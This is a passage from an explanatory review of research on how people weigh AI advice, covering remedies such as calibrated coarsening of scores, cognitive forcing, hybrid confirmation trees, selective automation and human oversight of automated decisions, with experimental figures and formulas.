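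Some of this variation could just be in how readily people copy the AI. In the experiments with one-way advice, participants differed in their readiness to copy almost as much as in their judgement. Someone who copied everything would seem skilled on the questions the AI can solve and unskilled on the rest. But in ChatBench, people who did well with the AI on one kind of question usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.80, so copying can't be the main explanation.

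Riedl and Weidmann's explanation is that some people are better at working out what the AI knows and what it has misunderstood. They scored users' messages for signs of this thinking. People with higher scores did better when they used the AI but not when they worked alone, and the AI's replies improved at moments when a user's messages showed more of this thinking. It is uncertain which causes which, because a good reply may also lead the user to write a more thoughtful message.

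## What reduces the loss

Some people are better than others at judging where an AI is reliable, so one remedy is to teach the rest. Another is to change what the AI shows. A third is to remove the need for people to weigh the AI's answer against their own, either by combining the two answers with a fixed rule or by giving each case to only the person or the AI. So far the evidence is strongest for the third remedy and weakest for teaching.

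### Training and practice

The fact-checkers erred mainly by being overconfident in their own evidence, so teaching people to be less sure of themselves seems sensible. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an attempt to do this by showing people an AI's uncertainty. The 300 participants estimated how likely each image was to show blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images, an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, and neither for the final 180.

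The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given that accuracy. A second group saw the same probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy. After the correction, over 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. A third group saw only the AI's answers, without probabilities.

Calibration error fell by about a third in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. The other two groups ended about as badly calibrated as they began, even though they had received the right answer to 100 of their judgements. Most participants were overconfident at first, and seeing the cautious probabilities apparently helped that group learn how unsure to be.

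However, they became less sure about everything instead of learning which images deserved doubt. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 and 3.0 in the other groups, and these differences could be due to chance. This kind of training can therefore reduce overconfidence without making people better at choosing when to follow an AI. The final test was in the same session and didn't include the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasts or whether it helps people use advice.

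Practice with an AI made the fact-checkers faster, but Agarwal and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed over 30 or 40 statements, even with feedback after each one. More encouragingly, the trivia players became much better at picking the right agent. Watching two agents compete on the same questions probably makes it easier to learn what to trust than watching one AI succeed and fail.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reviews older research on training people out of biases. Most of that research suggests that training fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, which fits this pattern.

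Simply encouraging people to evaluate AI recommendations critically may sometimes work. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers who received this encouragement made more accurate and fairer decisions. That makes sense if the officers had been accepting recommendations too readily. The same encouragement could easily worsen the decisions of the clinicians who read knee scans, because they already overruled the AI too often.

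### Making people think first

Another approach makes it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. People had to make their own decision first, wait before the AI's answer appeared, or ask to see it. They accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

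Cognitive forcing targets people who stop looking at the case once they have an answer. But people also accept wrong advice less often when they simply listen to the AI less, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that they use the AI better. Later results are mixed for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. This improved the level of reliance in the rearrest experiment but didn't clearly benefit physicians using the GPT-4 assistant. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether loan specialists had to state a probability before seeing the second piece of information, which was usually the AI's signal, and found no systematic effect on their decisions.

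A system can also flag important decisions without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles. At critical moments, an AI either revealed the best move or only warned that the decision was important. Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer when they had to play without help again. The warnings helped less at the critical moment but also improved the moves that followed.

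The warnings gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of the recommended moves, while weaker players gained less. This is consistent with a warning being only as useful as the thinking it prompts. Because a warning doesn't include the AI's answer, it can't lead anyone to overweight that answer, but it also can't help someone who looks carefully and still doesn't know what to do.

### Explanations and stated confidence

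The evidence that explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad is poor. Berger and colleagues examined over 50,000 decisions across 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its answers. They found no clear pattern of people becoming better at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to take it. An explanation can also be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can give users unjustified confidence.

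Showing the AI's confidence in each answer has worked better. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that it helped people adjust their trust from case to case, while explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect. The paper also notes that better-adjusted trust may not improve decisions unless people know something the AI doesn't. If a person lacks knowledge in the same cases where the AI is unsure, seeing its low confidence doesn't give her a better answer.

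Showing people an AI's calibrated confidence keeps them from misjudging how reliable an answer is, but it doesn't stop them from trusting themselves too much. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability for every statement and still overruled the AI too often when its confidence was high.

### Showing less

People can sometimes make better decisions when the AI gives them less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose "calibrated coarsening", which replaces an exact score with a message showing only whether the score is above or below a carefully chosen threshold.

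Here is an invented example of how it can work. A loan specialist should approve applicants who are more likely than not to repay, and half of all applicants do. The AI has already taken into account everything she can see, so she should simply follow its score. Instead, she gives its log odds half their proper weight and adds them to her own impression, which puts the odds of repayment at 1 to 2. Three equally common kinds of applicant have scores above 50%:

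| AI's score | Her probability if she sees the score | Her decision | Her decision if told only "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | Deny | Approve |
| 90% | 60% | Approve | Approve |
| 95% | 69% | Approve | Approve |

With the vaguer message, she doesn't know which kind of applicant she is looking at. Her three probabilities average 56%, so she approves them all, as she should. The message has grouped the kind of applicant she would have got wrong with two she would have got right.

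Giving only a range instead of the exact score can also backfire. If her own impression had been worse, with odds of 1 to 4, she would still have approved the applicant with a score of 95%. If she had been told only "above 50%", she would have arrived at an average of 39% and denied all three. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a designer knew what the specialist had concluded from the application, some two-level message would always work better than the exact score for a person who doesn't update ideally. Designers rarely know this. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is then approximately the score at which someone with only the AI's information should change her decision.

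A test of the idea used 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications with known outcomes, ten in each of five conditions: seeing no AI output, seeing the AI's exact probability of repayment, or seeing only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Since both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold according to the theory was 50%.

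The specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% message than with the exact probability, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between their accuracy with the exact probability and that of an ideal user. These rounded figures imply that an ideal user would have gained about 12 points from the AI, while the specialists gained 2 with the exact probability and 6 with the vaguer message.

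The setting was unusually favourable to this remedy because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so anything that pushed them towards its answer was likely to help. People with evidence of their own need to know whether the AI's confidence is 55% or 95%, since that tells them when to rely on themselves. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 72.3% when people saw exact probabilities and 72.5% when they saw only three levels (24%, 57% and 81%), which is no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a two-level signal would be best there if the aim were only to make people agree with the AI. Coarse signals therefore seem to counter underweighting and overconfidence, but they give people less help in deciding which advice to reject.

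Setting a separate threshold for each person might improve accuracy further. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that personal thresholds would differ from the general one for about 45% of the specialists and raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test this. Among the fact-checkers, the predicted gain from tailoring the policy to different groups was at most half a point.

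### Advice designed for the person who gets it

Developers usually train an AI to be right as often as possible rather than to improve the decisions of the people it advises. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) compared the two aims in an online experiment where people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. People did better with recommendations designed to add to what they knew than with ones designed to pick the best applicants. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. Its users did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

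Wolczynski and colleagues would tailor advice to each expert, using data on how good her decisions are, how confident she is and when she accepts advice. Their system stays silent when its advice isn't worth the time needed to consider it. In a simple yes-or-no case, suppose the AI disagrees with an expert and is right with probability $q$, and she accepts its answer with probability $a$ whether or not it is right. Let $B$ be the benefit of a right decision over a wrong one and $k$ the cost of her time. The advice is worth giving if

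$$a\,(2q-1)\,B > k.$$

If an AI is right in 70% of disagreements and people accept its recommendation in 30% of them, giving a recommendation in a disagreement gains 12% of $B$ on average. If the AI is right in only half of them, it should not give one.

Withholding bad advice reduces discrimination loss because people can't follow advice they never receive. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this approach on real-world data but with simulated users, so the evidence is less direct than that from the hiring experiment. Users also need to know what it means when the system gives no recommendation. Clinicians new to AI missed more disease when a system withheld predictions.

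### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

If people give the AI's evidence half its proper weight, a designer could compensate by doubling the log odds the system displays. When the AI's estimate is 80%, the system would show 94%, which someone who halves the log odds would treat as 80%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites some support for this idea, a 2022 experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more certain than it was.

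Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much exaggerating the AI's probabilities would help their fact-checkers. If people responded to exaggerated probabilities as they had to unaltered ones, the best policy would be to show 100% for any probability of 75% or more and 0% for any probability of 32% or less. Accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% when showing the unaltered probabilities.

But people would eventually notice that many of the "100%" statements were false. They would learn to read "100%" as the average of all cases from 75% upwards, and could no longer tell a 75% case from a 95% one. Accuracy would then fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than if the AI had reported its true confidence. Nobody has tested how long this learning takes. It could be slow, because the people judging photographs changed their behaviour so little when told how accurate their AI was.

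In the white blood cell experiment, people learned best from a display that was too cautious, so exaggeration might improve today's decisions while making people more overconfident in later ones. The paper also says that its result doesn't justify covertly misreporting an AI's uncertainty, and that any altered display should be explicit, with the accurate probability still available. But users who know about an exaggeration would have good reason to discount it at once.

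### Combining separate judgements

The remedies so far leave the person to weigh the AI's answer against their own. Berger and colleagues replace that weighing with a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI.

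Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of each person and $p_A$ the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_A + p_H^2\,(1-p_A) + p_H(1-p_H)\,p_A.$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the one who is.

For ordinary advice-taking, let $h$ be the share of right advice that people adopt when it contradicts them, and $f$ the share of wrong advice. Accuracy is then

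$$p_H\,p_A + p_H\,(1-p_A)(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,h.$$

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, independently of each other. Berger and colleagues found that people who were wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time ($h=0.34$), and people who were right adopted incorrect advice 20% of the time ($f=0.20$). At those rates, people who take advice would be right 75.4% of the time. If a second person, fresh to the case, decided whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, the decision would be right 82.6% of the time. This rule does better because the second person would reach the right answer 70% of the time, while someone who has already answered wrongly adopts it from the AI only about a third of the time.

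The rule did better than advice in all ten datasets examined, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 conditions. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, where the second person was barely better than chance. The weakest decision-makers gained 8 points, and the strongest gained 1.9.

These gains require extra work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. The real results also differ from the formula's predictions because the errors weren't independent. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. If the errors had been independent, the second person would have been right equally often in both kinds of disagreement. A majority vote doesn't prevent double counting, because it treats the three votes as separate evidence even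 when some of them rest on the same misleading feature.

Across all ten datasets, the rule resolved about 62% of disagreements correctly, no better than always siding with the AI. Its advantage over advice-taking therefore seems to come mostly from stopping people from sticking with their first answer. In some datasets it did more than this, and where people with advice already beat the AI alone, the rule beat it by a wider margin.

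Two people can overturn the AI only by agreeing against it. With independent errors, it follows from the formula that letting them do so improves on the AI alone only if

$$\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2 > \frac{p_A}{1-p_A}.$$

When two people and an AI decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, an AI that is right 90% of the time will outperform the vote unless each person is right more than 75% of the time. A simple majority vote will therefore become a poor rule as AI improves, unless the people are very good too. Weighting the votes can do better, but the weights have to be learned from past cases.

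### Letting the AI decide some cases

Selective automation lets the AI decide some cases and sends the rest to a human. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared five arrangements, two of which used selective automation. In the first, the AI decided every statement to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people saw its probability for the rest. In the second, the thresholds were 39% and 68%, and people knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true. In the remaining three arrangements, people decided every statement.

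| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement, counting automated ones as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, probabilities shown for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation, nothing shown for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| No automation, three-level signal | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| No automation, probabilities shown | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| No automation, nothing shown | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

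The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People who had to decide every statement scored lower than that even with the AI's help, while both forms of automation scored higher and took less than half the time. Showing the AI's probabilities raised scores by 3.5 points when people decided everything. When the AI decided the cases where it had high confidence, showing them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

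The researchers' formula for combining the AI's probabilities with people's own reached 75.3%, so by that measure dividing the cases achieved almost all that better weighing could have. People could add little when the AI was confident and learn little from it when it was unsure, so hardly any statements required them to combine two strong pieces of evidence. The radiologists' results suggested a similar division, in which few cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

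Dividing the cases between the AI and the physician can even replace some of the work of combining their judgments. For the rare disease, one flag wasn't enough to justify follow-up, but two independent flags were. Suppose the AI clears everyone it doesn't flag and sends the physician only the other 1,069 of every 100,000 patients. If she knows that 6.5% of the patients she receives are sick, her own flag raises the probability to 83%, and she makes all the right follow-up decisions while reading about 1% of the cases. If nobody tells her, she will still assume that 1 in 1,000 are sick and dismiss her own flag. People need to know what kind of cases they are getting, even if they never see the AI's output.

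Selective automation removes the errors people make when weighing a confident AI's advice, but the AI's own confident mistakes remain, and nobody will see them. Selective automation also depends on the AI's probabilities being calibrated for the cases it decides, because those probabilities determine whether the AI or a person decides each case.

### What changes with a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues' forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol also covers selective automation. It uses 5,000 of the statements.

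| AI | AI alone | People shown its probabilities | Best mix of automation and people | Share of statements people decide in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, requiring a person to decide every statement was slightly better than leaving everything to the AI. With Sol and web search, it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. Under the best mix, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but this would improve accuracy by less than half a point. The AI would be only just too unsure to decide most of those statements itself, so people would be only slightly more accurate than the AI.

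The gap between Sol and people may be larger than measured. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, Sol was wrong on about 5% of statements, not 14%. Still, these results are for short factual claims that anyone can look up. A doctor who can examine the patient, or a judge who hears from the defendant, may have much more to add.

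### Separate roles and the final say

The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiology should stop relying on a doctor and an AI reading the same image together. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they think radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. They propose three ways to separate the work. The AI can prepare the patient's background before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can interpret the image first and leave the report to the AI. A hospital can also divide the cases, for instance by letting the AI clear normal scans and pass the abnormal ones to radiologists.

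The radiology and fact-checking experiments support dividing the cases, but they provide much less evidence about the first two proposals, which divide the work on a single case. A radiologist who begins with an AI-written summary may still anchor on it, or miss something it left out. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes in real clinics.

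The first reason to give a person the final say is accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that US mortgage lenders remain liable for loans that break the rules even if an automated system recommended approval. Lenders that leave decisions entirely to an AI may also find it hard to defend those decisions against a claim of discrimination.

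This is a good reason to make somebody answerable for every decision, but it doesn't follow that the person should see the AI's advice and then choose. Someone who approves whatever the AI recommends can take the blame without adding any judgement. Under Berger and colleagues' rule, at least one person has reached every final answer independently, so a hospital or bank can point to a human judgement. In their data, the rule lost little or no accuracy compared with the AI alone.

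People may also know facts that the AI doesn't have access to. Liu's *The Value of Man in AI + Man* discusses a study of small-business lending in which loan officers recorded such facts in written comments, including a firm's prospects, support from the owner's family, personal referrals and the explanation for a lawsuit. The AI's confidence doesn't indicate whether such facts exist. For example, a score of 95% can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about an applicant whose main customer has just gone bankrupt.

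Letting people overrule the AI helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. The fact-checkers failed this test when the AI was confident, and so did most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. The judges who passed it said they gave more weight to facts that the algorithm didn't consider. A sensible rule might therefore let people overrule a confident AI only when they can name a relevant fact that it didn't have. No experiment described here has tested such a rule.

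The strongest reason to keep people involved is that some cases will be unlike those the developers used to train and test the AI. The AI's probabilities may be wrong for these cases, and selective automation relies on those probabilities to decide which cases a person should see. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI as conditions slowly change, but this doesn't help with a new disease or a sudden recession. Poulidis and colleagues worry that a loan officer who is used to following recommendations will be unprepared for such cases. The chess players in their study struggled when the help stopped, though only over the next few moves of a game.

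Having a person approve every decision takes a lot of work, and it is a weak safeguard against this if she has stopped looking. It takes less work to have people judge a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the AI's answers. The sample will show if the AI's confident answers begin to go wrong, and judging it will keep people in practice on ordinary cases as well as doubtful ones.
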